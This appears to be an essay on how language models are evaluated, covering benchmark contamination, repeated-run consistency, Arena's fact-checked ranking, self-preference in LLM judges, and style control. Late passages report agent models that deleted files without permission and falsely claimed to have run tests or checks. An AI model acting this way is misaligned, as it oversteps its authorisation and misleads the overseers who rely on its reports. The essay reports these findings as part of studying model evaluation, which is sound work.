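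### Leaked, worn-out and faulty questions

Contamination is the most familiar weakness of fixed questions. Epoch AI suspects it in the case of one Chinese model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, on SimpleQA Verified.

The usual defence against leaks is to keep questions secret. Google publishes half of the FACTS memory questions and holds back the rest. Artificial Analysis ranks models by an index of nine tests, and since October tests with private questions or answers have made up 60 percent of it. A much higher score on the published questions than on the secret ones would suggest a leak. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private parts of AA-Omniscience were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. That isn't yet much evidence against leaks, because Artificial Analysis had just chosen new public questions so that the two parts would match. A gap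 that opens up later would be more informative.

But when a test is secret, outsiders can't rerun it or check its answer key for mistakes. They have to trust whoever holds the questions, and fixed tests were appealing partly because they didn't require that trust.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. By 2024 leading models did so well on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two older sets of factual questions, that the scores no longer separated them. Designers respond by removing easy questions and adding hard ones, which keeps a test useful for comparing models but makes its scores harder to interpret. When Haas and colleagues removed the easiest questions in their last step, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score fell from 58.4 to 55.6, although the model was the same. Because the test leaves out easy questions, this score does not mean that the model answered 44 percent of everyday questions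 wrongly. Changing the questions also means that old models must be run again before their scores can be compared with new ones.

The tests themselves also contain mistakes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found invalid questions in every benchmark it discusses, from 2 percent of the mathematics questions in MMLU to 42 percent of GSM-8K. A few bad questions matter little when models score 40 percent, but they matter a lot when scores are near the top. If 3 percent of the questions are faulty, a model that scores 98 percent may just have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answer key. Someone can at least find and correct a bad question, as SimpleQA Verified did, whereas a vote for a false answer looks like any other vote.

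### Answers longer than a name or a date

Most people ask a chatbot for explanations, which may contain dozens of claims, rather than for a single name. Wei and colleagues wrote that they didn't know whether models that do well on short answers also get long ones right. The grader for SimpleQA Verified looks only at the direct answer and ignores additional statements unless they contradict the answer key. A model could give the correct height of Kilimanjaro, wrongly add that the mountain is in Kenya, and still get full marks.

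For each question in the image part of FACTS, people wrote a list of relevant facts and marked the essential ones. A language model then checks whether the answer includes enough of the essential facts and whether anything in it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. An answer has to pass both checks. One model's description of a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was in white on the mural, when it was in black below the mural.

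This design addresses Arena's complaint that a model can be perfectly factual by saying nothing, since an empty answer would fail the first check. It also shows that one model can do better than another on one check and worse on the other. Gemini 3 Pro passed the first check 68 percent of the time and GPT-5 passed it 60 percent of the time, but on the second check GPT-5 was ahead, with 65 percent to Gemini's 57.

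But the grading is much less certain than for a name or a date. Cheng and colleagues compared the automated judge with human raters, who agreed with only 63 percent of the contradictions it reported. A difference of two or three points between models on such a test could easily come from the judge's errors.

### Right once, or right every time

Even a clean test of well-chosen questions can make a model look better than it is if the model answers each question only once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google published in November, measured how often models get easy questions right on every attempt.

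The test has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has one original prompt and three close variants, with different names, a different order or a different layout. Some prompts ask about a picture, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam. The researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five leading models had failed it in four tries and at least three of four people had solved it. They then gave each prompt to 18 models six times.

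Suppose a model gets a prompt right on five of its six runs, so its ordinary accuracy is 83 percent. If we draw four of the six runs at random, at least one is certain to be right, so the model scores 100 percent on the most generous measure. The chance that all four are right is 33 percent, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four runs avoid the wrong one. The strictest measure multiplies these chances across all four prompts in the family. A model that gets every run right on three prompts and one run wrong on the fourth therefore scores 33 percent for that family.

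The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. On the strictest measure, which required all 16 answers to be right, they averaged 85.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 80.5. Small differences between models grew on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind over 16 answers. Some of this is arithmetic, since any small error rate compounds over 16 answers, and 4.4 points of Claude's shortfall came from refusals and cut-off answers. But errors also compound for a company that runs a model thousands of times a day.

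In most families where a top model failed any prompt, it failed only one of the four and solved the other three on every run. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. A test with only one wording per question would have made the models look better or worse depending on the wording used.

Kelly and colleagues' figures reflect how well models read images more than how factual they are. Misreading images caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and on text alone the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 percent on the strictest measure. Only 8 percent of the errors were of the type most relevant to factuality, in which the model accepted a false premise or gave the stock answer to a famous riddle despite a change to a key detail. The questions were also selected because they trip models up. It isn't clear that people would do better, since they got 90.8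 percent of the original prompts right on a single try, which is below the best models, and they weren't tested 16 times as the models were.

Still, Kelly and colleagues could measure consistency only because they had fixed questions and known answers. In a battle, each model normally answers one wording of a question once, so a voter who sees a good answer can't tell whether the model would give another if asked again.

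### Do the scores predict what people prefer?

Arena's builders can accept all of this and still object that people don't use chatbots to look up the founding dates of Colombian towns. The answer key also doesn't cover whether the illustrator's email will annoy her client. Defenders of benchmarks reply with evidence that models with high scores are mostly the ones people like.

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tested this with four versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran each version on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. They also paid 2,104 people to compare each version's answers with those of GPT-3.5 on more than 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations. At least three people rated each pair on a scale from 1 to 7. The prompts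 included requests for the name of the tallest mountain in the world, a recipe for minestrone, and a politer way to tell a neighbour to stop parking in one's space.

Scores on most benchmarks correlated strongly with these ratings, but models that scored higher on most benchmarks tended to get lower ratings for safety and for resisting attempts to elicit dishonest or harmful answers. Ratings for open-ended questions and for help with language, such as the note to the neighbour, were unrelated to most benchmarks. The researchers also fitted a formula to three of the models and used it to predict the ratings of the fourth. The predictions were generally close.

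But each of these correlations is calculated from only four models, which come from one family and differ mainly in size. Larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so any two abilities that improve with size will correlate strongly in such a group, even if they have nothing else in common. Four models can yield at most three underlying dimensions, whatever the data, so it isn't informative that three account for all the correlations, though Schaeffer and colleagues treat this as meaningful. They do warn that the small sample limits how far the results apply to other models. Their raters were also judging answers to other people's prompts, so the study can't capture the private purposes that arenas are meant to reveal.

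Other comparisons, which use more models, show that how closely test scores correlate with votes depends on the test and the set of votes. MixEval, a benchmark that Ni, Xue and colleagues published in 2024, matched questions that people had asked on the web with similar ones from existing tests. Its ranking of models correlated with Chatbot Arena's at 0.96. Votes on compar:IA correlate less closely, at 0.717, with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and Arena has found only a weak correlation between preference and factuality.

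Where benchmark scores predict votes well, a developer can use a benchmark as a cheap first check on whether a new model is likely to do well with voters. A strong link between scores and votes doesn't mean that voters notice which answers are true, as an example with six imaginary models shows.

| Model | True answers (%) | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1100 |
| B | 55 | 1200 |
| C | 70 | 1300 |
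| D | 90 | 1440 |
| E | 91 | 1430 |
| F | 92 | 1420 |

Suppose the voters in this example always choose the answer that reads better and never notice an error. The models that write better are also more accurate, because larger models and longer training improve both. The correlation between the two columns is 0.997.

The 320-point gap between A and F means that F wins about 86 percent of their battles. Since these voters don't notice errors, F wins just as often in the rare battle where A is right and F is wrong. The votes contain no information about which of the two answers is true, even though the correlation is nearly perfect.

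A weak correlation can also mislead. Voters might catch every false claim they see, but their ratings could still differ a good deal from a factuality benchmark if most of their prompts asked for limericks and emails. A correlation across models compares averages, so it can't show what happened in any one battle.

At the top of the table, voters rank D above E and E above F, the reverse of their order by accuracy. This barely affects the correlation because the three models differ by only two points in accuracy and 20 in rating, while the whole table spans 52 points in accuracy and 340 in rating. Nearly all of the agreement comes from the weak models at the bottom. The coefficient of 0.997 would therefore mislead anyone choosing between D and F, and most buyers are choosing among the leading models.

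The top models are also close together in the real rankings, both on Arena and elsewhere. The five best models on *Humanity's First Exam* were within about two points of each other on a single try. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on Arena, Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience, and GPT-6.2 Astra on *Humanity's First Exam*. The three measure different things, so all of them could be right. But the quiz writer can't use a correlation across hundreds of models to decide which of these to ask about Kilimanjaro, or to learn whether voters would notice the swapped digits. For that, someone has to check the two answers in a battle and then see which one the voter picked.

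## The case for ranking on votes and checked facts together

On 14 July 2026 Arena began fact-checking a sample of its own battles and offering a ranking that uses the results alongside the votes. Arena, which had built its name on human preference, conceded at the launch that people find some qualities of an answer hard to judge, including correctness. It treats preference and factuality as two signals, each incomplete. Votes show which answer suited the person who asked, and fact-checks show which answer got more of its claims right. Arena's earlier remedy, style control, does not take into account whether an answer is true.

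Fact-checking the answers in real battles also covers some of what answer keys miss. The questions are always new, and the answers are full-length, including the side remarks that a grader of names and dates ignores. If the quiz writer doesn't know Kilimanjaro's height and votes for the smooth answer, a fact-checker can still catch the swapped digits.

The combined ranking is optional. Arena's main table ranks models by votes alone unless the reader selects "Factuality" from the menu of corrections in the filters.

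### From a battle to a factuality outcome

Arena first draws battles at random. It then splits each answer into atomic claims, each of which asserts one thing. "Kilimanjaro, in Tanzania, is 5,895 metres high" contains two. Arena keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. A claim about the US president's age qualifies, as does one about the default setting of a function in PyTorch, a programming library. Claims about whether the president is doing a good job, or about the age of a boy in an invented story, do not. Arena counts a claim as true if credible online sources support it.

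Next, several search agents (language models that search the web) check each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims it has already verified. The adjustment should calibrate the probabilities, so that about 80 percent of claims rated at 80 percent are true.

An answer's score is the average probability of its claims. If the two answers in a battle average *p* and *q*, the factuality outcome for the first answer is:

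outcome = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*p* − *q*) / *T*))

The outcome runs from 0 (a complete loss) to 1 (a complete win), and equal averages give 0.5. The constant *T*, called the temperature, sets how large a difference in accuracy must be to count as a clear win.

Suppose the agents give the clumsy Kilimanjaro answer 0.97 for its height and 0.93 for saying that the length of the climb depends on the route, an average of 0.95. They give the smooth answer 0.05 for its height and 0.93 for its figure of five to nine days, an average of 0.49. With a temperature of 0.1, the clumsy answer gets 0.99 of a win. If the averages had differed by only 0.05, the better answer would have got 0.62 of a win.

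Arena chooses the temperature so that factuality outcomes vary as much as votes do. Most votes are a full win or a full loss, so the factuality outcomes have to be nearly as lopsided. If a quarter of votes are ties, the two sides of a typical factuality outcome would be about 0.93 and 0.07. An ordinary difference in accuracy between two answers therefore counts almost as much as a vote. With a much higher temperature, most outcomes would be close to 0.5, and the fact-checks would do little to separate the models.

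### Answers with nothing to check

In about 24 percent of text battles, neither answer contains a checkable claim. In others only one does. Arena handles the cases as follows.

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factuality outcome |
|---|---|
| Both | Depends on the difference between their averages |
| One, and its claims are true on the whole | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false on the whole | Loss for the answer that made them |
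| Neither | None, but the vote still counts |

An answer that makes no claims can therefore tie or win on factuality, but it can't lose. Arena intends this because it wants the factuality part to measure only the harm of confident misstatements, and it relies on voters to vote against answers that contain no claims.

Ranking on votes and checked facts together should work against the crudest form of evasion, refusing every request. A model that does this might win 52 percent of its factuality outcomes, because it ties with truthful opponents and beats the few that are mostly wrong. But voters dislike refusals, as Movva and colleagues found, so it might win only 15 percent of votes. With factuality counting for a quarter, its combined share would be about 24 percent, which puts it some 200 points behind its opponents.

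However, under this rule, a correct and detailed account of how a law came about only ties with a reply that dodges the question. Any reward for being informative must come from the vote.

### One rating from two kinds of result

Arena fits a single rating for each model to the factuality and preference results together, in what it calls a composite Bradley-Terry model, rather than calculating two separate ratings and averaging them.

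Maximum likelihood amounts to searching for the ratings with the smallest loss, a number that measures how badly the ratings predict the recorded results. The composite model has one loss for votes and one for factuality outcomes, and a weight *w* determines how much each matters:

total loss = (1 − *w*) × vote loss + *w* × factuality loss

There is also a small penalty that discourages extreme ratings. The default for *w* is 0.25, or 25 percent.

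Consider two models, A and B. A wins 60 percent of the votes but only 40 percent of the factuality outcomes. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each loss is an average over its own battles, and leave out the small penalty. If the ratings give A a probability *P* of winning, the losses are:

vote loss = −(0.6 ln *P* + 0.4 ln(1 − *P*))

factuality loss = −(0.4 ln *P* + 0.6 ln(1 − *P*))

Adding three quarters of the first to one quarter of the second gives −(0.55 ln *P* + 0.45 ln(1 − *P*)), which is smallest when *P* is 0.55. The fit is therefore the same as if A had won 55 percent of a single set of battles. A's lead falls from about 70 points on votes alone to about 35.

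| Factuality weight | A's combined share | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 70 |
| 25% | 55% | 35 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 45% | −35 |
| 100% | 40% | −70 |

At the default weight, one percentage point of votes offsets three percentage points of factuality outcomes. Model B would have to win 80 percent of the factuality outcomes to tie with model A.

At this weight, a model that tied with the leader on votes but won only 30 percent of the factuality outcomes against it would end up about 35 points behind. That is a large gap near the top of the table, where 34 points separated first place from fifteenth in November. Arena says this weight will leave models that aren't factual "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". The arithmetic supports that, as long as the leading models stay this close on votes.

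Arena had fact-checked roughly 130,000 text battles by July, whereas its text ranking used more than 9 million votes in November. With the vote and fact-check losses averaged separately, these figures give one fact-checked battle about as much influence on the ratings as 24 votes. This is why the confidence intervals tend to widen as the factuality weight increases.

### What two million claims showed

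By the launch, Arena had labelled more than 1.3 million claims from those text battles and more than 700,000 from about 40,000 battles on Search Arena, where models can look things up. It rated 87 percent of the text claims and 89 percent of the search claims as true.

The search answers look slightly better by that measure, but they are also longer, averaging nearly ten claims each against five for the text answers. That works out to about one false claim per search answer and about two for every three text answers, so the text answers look better when ranked by the number of errors per answer. Neither figure shows whether search helps, because the two groups answer different questions. Arena automatically sends prompts that seem to need the web to Search Arena.

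Accuracy varied a little by field. Models made the fewest false claims in mathematics, did reasonably well in software, medicine and science, and did worst on legal and government questions. A model's answer about a legal rate of interest, for example, is probably worth checking.

Models' factuality and preference scores were weakly and positively correlated, but most of the models that led on votes lost points as the factuality weight rose. A weak correlation is enough to produce this pattern, so the pattern does not show that voters are drawn to false answers. If a school ranks its pupils on a mix of height and running speed, most of the tallest pupils will slip down the list, even if tall pupils run slightly faster than short ones, because few of them are equally exceptional runners. Similarly, a model that is first on votes has little room to rise when a second measure is added.

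The differences between developers are more informative, because this effect should affect all the leading models. As the factuality weight rose, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models gained points or held steady. Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models lost points or held steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily. Most open models also fell, with exceptions from Mistral and Tencent. Arena concludes that people generally prefer Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest ones are generally more factual.

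Newer models were not reliably more accurate either, even when they won more votes. Nearly every developer's models had been gaining votes over time, but only OpenAI's flagship models had also become steadily more factual. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, remained the most factual Opus model until version 4.8. The Grok 4.1 series was much less accurate than Grok 4, and later versions recovered some of the loss.

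These results are from July, and most of the developers have released new models since. They also don't match the results of tests with answer keys. Claude 4.1 Opus finished ahead of GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience, and Gemini 3 Pro came first on Google's FACTS test, although Arena finds that Gemini models seem to be getting less factual.

The two results cover different model versions and different tasks. AA-Omniscience tests models on hard questions and lets them decline to answer, while Arena checks whatever claims a model makes while helping a user. A model could be cautious about obscure case law and still get dates wrong in a casual answer about Venice, so neither result shows which developer's models are the most factual in general.

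### How much accuracy should count

Arena defends the 25 percent weight on factuality as heavy enough to keep unfactual models away from the top and light enough to respect the nuances of human preference. But 15 or 40 percent might also meet both conditions. The right weight depends on the reader, since someone writing a quiz might want 75 percent and someone who wants a limerick might want zero.

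Readers can't set their own weight, though Arena said in July that its method would support this. It has published charts of how models' scores change as the weight goes from 0 to 100 percent. Up to late October, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records no change to the weight or to the ranking's optional status.

The simplest alternative is to print the two ratings side by side, much as HUMAINE reports separate results for trust and communication style. Of two models with the same combined score, one might be popular but inaccurate and the other accurate but a bit dull, and a pharmacist and a novelist would want to know which is which. People who just want a recommendation will read a single number, and it gives developers chasing first place a reason to improve on both ratings. Arena could keep these benefits and still show the two ratings to anyone who wants them.

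### Errors that an average conceals

The factuality score weights every claim in an answer equally. If the smooth Kilimanjaro answer also said that the mountain is in Tanzania, is a volcano and is the highest in Africa, and the agents rated each of these claims at 0.98, the answer's average would rise from 0.49 to 0.78. The clumsy answer's win would shrink from 0.99 to 0.84, even though the quiz writer would still read out the wrong height.

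The same method can be too harsh on small slips. An answer that gives the wrong month for a composer's premiere loses as much as one that gets the composer's name wrong. Arena admits that its checking is "very pedantic", more so than the average person would be, and gives this as a reason not to rank on factuality alone. But giving factuality less weight reduces the penalty for the wrong name as much as for the wrong month.

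The image part of FACTS avoids some of this by having people mark the essential facts for each question in advance. Nobody can do that for prompts that users write on the spot. Arena could use a language model to rate how much each claim matters, but a claim's importance depends on why the person asked, which is often unclear from the prompt.

Many mistakes don't appear as claims that a search agent could check. A program may crash, or a summary may misstate a contract that only the user has. Advice on a medicine may be correct in every sentence but omit a dangerous drug interaction. Arena gives the example of a model that reports having run all the tests on a piece of code when it ran none. Arena calls this a hallucination, and considers hallucination a broader problem than factuality and harder to measure. Many of Arena's prompts concern software, so such cases are not rare.

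In October 2026, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, a ranking separate from its vote-based one. Arena says the index covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions in which models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with tools instead of only writing answers. Arena checks these sessions for actions that the user didn't authorise, statements credited to the wrong source and false reports that a task is complete. Even leading models deleted files without permission and said they had done checks that they hadn't. A reader who wants to know how often a model misleads people would need to consult both rankings.

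### Language models as fact-checkers

Checking two million claims by hand, at five minutes each, would take one person working full time more than 80 years. Arena also argues that language models are increasingly better than people at checking facts, and that people increasingly ask about subjects they don't know, where they are least likely to catch an error when they vote.

Even an accurate checker will wrongly flag many claims when most claims are true. Suppose 87 percent of claims are true and the checker is right 95 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Out of 1,000 claims, it would correctly flag about 124 of the 130 false ones but also flag about 44 of the 870 true ones, so about a quarter of the flagged claims would be true. Arena's use of probabilities reduces the effect of these mistakes, because it penalises a doubtful claim less than a clear falsehood. And if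 the mistakes fall equally on every model, they make the ranking less precise without favouring any model.

The greater danger is that the checkers judge some models more leniently than others. In Arena's September study, LLM judges chose their own answers 70 percent more often than people chose them. At that rate, if people chose a model's answers in 40 of 100 battles, the model would choose its own in 68 when acting as judge.

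Other researchers find the same tendency. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did. Every model favoured itself, even those whose answers were among the weakest. Better models may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability doesn't reduce self-preference and can make it worse.

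Stopping models from judging their own answers may not be enough, because they may also favor answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines judges that evaluate answers from their own model family but never their own answers, and it cites earlier research that found judges prefer their family's answers. Google's guidance on auditing LLM judges also warns that they can give related models higher scores and miss incorrect answers altogether, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

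Some of this apparent favouritism has other causes. A strong model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) tested this on questions with known answers and found that strong models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified, but did harm when the judge had got the question wrong. A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, and might have picked another model's wrong answer just as readily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added a baseline to separate this general confusion from favouritism, and only 51 percent of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant.

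Arena's 70 percent figure needs similar care because it compares judges with human voters, who can miss errors. A judge that noticed such an error in a rival's answer would have good reason to disagree with the human vote. That could explain part of the difference, though it is hard to see why weak models would benefit too, as they did in the medical study.

Arena's fact-checkers also have an easier task than a judge, because they check one short claim at a time against the web. A judge chooses between two whole answers and might be swayed by a familiar style or line of reasoning. A checker can still share a mistake with the model it checks. If both learned the same false date, the checker may be too quick to accept a poor source that repeats it. Using several checkers and comparing their estimates with verified claims should limit this, but probabilities that are right on average can still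 be slightly too high for one developer's models and slightly too low for another's.

Arena doesn't say which models do the checking. This matters because one of the main findings is that OpenAI's models come out ahead, and the checkers could favour them. To test for favouritism, Arena could have people verify an equal number of claims from each developer's models, then recalculate the ranking with checkers from one developer at a time. The finding would be much more convincing if the GPT models gained points whichever checker Arena used.

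To avoid the weaknesses of general LLM judges in predicting preference, Arena bases its provisional ratings for new models on a reward model trained on millions of its votes. Arena reports that this reward model predicts people's choices 8 to 10 percent more accurately than leading LLM judges such as GPT-5. The same method wouldn't work for checking facts, because a model trained on votes learns to favor the answers voters like, including any with errors they missed. A fact-checker needs training or testing on claims that someone has verified.

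### A referee with customers

Some of the labs that Arena ranks also pay it for evaluations. In October 2026 investors put another $200 million into the company and valued it at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena's *$100M in eight months* calls the platform "free and independent" and describes its work with AI labs as transparent and open.

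Ranking by votes alone leaves the operator some discretion, such as over which battles to show and which votes to discard. Fact-checking adds a good deal more, because Arena now also decides which statements count as claims, which models check them, which sources are credible and how much the result affects the ranking. A small change to any of these decisions could help a paying customer without changing any votes.

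The results so far don't seem to favour big labs, since the ranking lowered the scores of models from Google, Anthropic and Meta. But the lower scores do those labs little harm while the table most people see leaves out factuality. Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair, because companies have no use for an evaluation they don't trust. That argument is stronger when outsiders can detect an unfair evaluation.

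Other researchers can already test the statistics, because Arena released its ranking software in December 2025 and the history of its leaderboards in April 2026. The fact-checks are harder to examine. Arena's launch post includes a viewer with a sample of the claims, but the findings about developers rest on two million verdicts that Arena's own system produced. An independent audit would need a random sample of the claims behind those verdicts, the sources the agents relied on, the probabilities they assigned, and people with time to look up each claim.

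## Whether presentation is a bias or part of a good answer

Voters see the layout of an answer before they read it, whereas a fact-checker ignores layout. In Findeis and colleagues' sample of Arena battles, structured formatting and length matched the votes more closely than any other trait. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small arena for ten models that AI agents had trained, where the longer answer won 72 percent of the votes that picked a winner.

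Some people think headings, bold type and length mislead voters by making an answer look thorough. Others think these features help readers, because a long answer may cover more and a clear layout makes information easier to find. An arena should correct for these features if they only make an answer look better, but if they help readers, the correction discards part of what makes an answer good.

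If someone asks how to bleed a radiator, five numbered steps with "turn the heating off first" in bold are easier to follow while doing the job than the same advice in a single paragraph, and it would be odd to call a preference for the steps a bias. But if someone asks for the capital of Australia, putting "Canberra" under a heading and repeating it in bold doesn't make the answer more useful.

### Style control

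In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users thought they should. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) proposed an explanation and introduced style control.

The method starts by counting four things in each answer: its tokens, headers, list items and pieces of bold text. For each of the four, it expresses the difference between the answers as a share of their total:

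difference = (count for A − count for B) / (count for A + count for B)

Dividing by the total expresses the gap as a proportion of the two answers' combined length. A gap of 20 tokens comes to 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescaled each difference so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a measure of how much the differences vary between battles.

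The four rescaled differences, *z*₁ to *z*₄, go into the Bradley-Terry model beside the two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

*s* = (*a* − *b*) × ln 10 / 400 + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄

Without the γ terms, this is the ordinary formula for ratings. Each γ is a style coefficient, and the software estimates all four, including the one for length, together with the ratings.

LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length. Since e^0.249 is 1.28, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation has 28 percent better odds of winning. If the two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the longer one would win 56 percent of the time, an advantage of about 43 rating points. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were all close to zero, at 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend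 to have more lists and the coefficient then included some of the effect of length.

Suppose model A wins 60 percent of its votes against model B, a lead of about 70 points. If A's answers are usually one standard deviation longer and the formatting is the same, the adjustment attributes 43 of those points to length. That leaves A with a lead of 27 points and a predicted win rate of only 54 percent if both models wrote at the same length.

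When LMSYS adjusted its leaderboard for style, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and xAI's Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth, and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. Style could therefore explain much of why the two small models had ranked so high and the Claude models so low, although LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational and that longer answers might really be better.

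*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later post by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and emotional tone to the list of features. Style control began as an option and, according to Huang and colleagues, has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. But in August 2025 Arena returned its ranking of models that search the web to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style affected votes differently there and the company wanted to study how.

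Arena wrote in July 2026 that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do," and it doesn't defend the default by calling style a bias. It was more concerned that a stylish answer could hide errors, which its factuality ranking is meant to measure directly.

Readers may reasonably want different versions of the table. A company that builds a product on a model can usually instruct it to write briefly and skip the bullet points, so it cares more about how models compare when style is equal. Someone who types a question into a chat window gets whatever style the developer chose, so the raw votes are closer to what they will experience.

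The style coefficients also change from one set of votes to the next. Huang and colleagues used the same four features in two rounds of voting in October 2026. The coefficient for bold text fell from 0.223 to −0.007, and the one for length rose from 0.169 to 0.394. However, each round had only about a thousand usable votes or fewer, and the agents had retrained their models in between. Adjusting for style still cut the first-round lead of NVIDIA's own version of the model over the best of the agents' versions from 21 points to one.

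### The French votes

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the most detailed study of presentation so far. It analyses 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner on compar:IA, the French government's arena. Zilinskas works for the arena. The main analysis of formatting covers 137,113 of these votes, across 116 models.

They first rebuilt each answer as the voter saw it when voting, because in about 11 percent of the battles the conversation continued afterwards, and the later text can't have influenced the vote. They then measured formatting and length, as LMSYS had, and added language features such as readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

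To measure variety, they took a window of 50 words, divided the number of different words in it by 50, moved the window along and averaged the results. A passage with 38 different words in 50 scores 0.76. Dividing the number of different words in a whole answer by its total word count would penalise long answers, because words repeat more as a text gets longer. The windowed score has almost no relation to length.

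The table below shows the percentage change in an answer's odds of winning when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. All the figures account for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Measured alone | With all formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0 | +19.0 | +11.0 |
| Headers | +22.3 | +9.1 | +6.8 |
| Lists | +16.8 | +6.6 | +1.7 |
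| Emoji | +8.8 | +3.5 | +3.3 |
| Code blocks | +4.8 | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Length | | | +8.3 |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8 |

A 19 percent increase in the odds raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50 percent to about 54 percent (1.19/2.19), which is 30 points on the rating scale. The 11 percent for bold text in the last column raises it to just under 53 percent, and the 16.8 percent for vocabulary raises it to about 54. None of these effects would decide many votes between a good answer and a bad one, but they matter in a ranking because the best models are so close together.

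The estimates for bold text, headers and lists shrink from left to right because long answers usually have more of all three. When the statistical model contains only one of these features, its estimate also includes the effects of whatever accompanies it. In the last column, the estimate for lists is indistinguishable from zero. The estimates for bold text and vocabulary variety were the most robust when Zilinskas and colleagues changed the features in the statistical model or kept only battles between randomly drawn language models. Readability scores added little.

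The figure for vocabulary variety is harder to interpret. A varied answer may be better written, or it may contain more of the technical terms needed to answer the question. The estimate fell to 13.3 percent when the researchers removed capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names, so names don't explain most of it. The researchers avoid calling the measure richness of language.

Among answers shorter than the median, one standard deviation of additional length was associated with 44.6 percent better odds of winning a vote, compared with 6.3 percent among longer answers. We would expect this difference if voters want a question answered fully and gain little from more words after that. It is harder to explain if they simply pick the longer answer.

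The estimates also varied by task, though Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts with untested keyword rules and treat the results as exploratory. Bold text was associated with better odds of winning for explanations (26.7 percent), summaries (34.7 percent) and advice (38.9 percent). The estimate for translations was −11.8 percent, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Code blocks helped in programming tasks and hurt in writing tasks. Voters therefore seem to like formatting mostly where it is useful, which supports the view that it is part of a good answer.

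### Longer conversations

In 11 percent of the French battles, the voter sent at least one follow-up before choosing. Bold text mattered much less in those battles. In the model with formatting alone, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1 percent higher odds of winning in battles without follow-ups and 7.4 percent in battles with them. When the model also included length and language, the figures were 15.8 and 3.1 percent. The estimate for vocabulary variety changed little, from 16.2 to 13.7 percent.

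One explanation, which Zilinskas and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is that bold text helps voters most when they have little else to judge by. After three exchanges, voters have also seen whether each model follows instructions and accepts corrections, and they may care less about how the text looks. This could support either side of the argument, since voters might be using bold text as a useful guide to a new answer or as a lazy substitute for reading it.

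People also choose whether to continue a conversation. Someone who sends three follow-ups about a tenancy dispute may be a more careful reader from the start than someone who asks one question and leaves. In that case, the difference would come from the people rather than the length of the conversation.

### Rankings that move and benchmarks that don't agree more

When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length and language together, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. By default, compar:IA's live table applies a simpler adjustment for length and formatting. In July 2026, that adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th on raw votes to first, and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

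GPT-5.3's rise doesn't prove that the adjustment works, because that argument assumes we already know which models are best. The same is true of the rise of the Claude models, which seemed to vindicate LMSYS in 2024. The adjustment that raised GPT-5.3 also left the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in fourth place and lowered the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th to 27th, which few people would have predicted.

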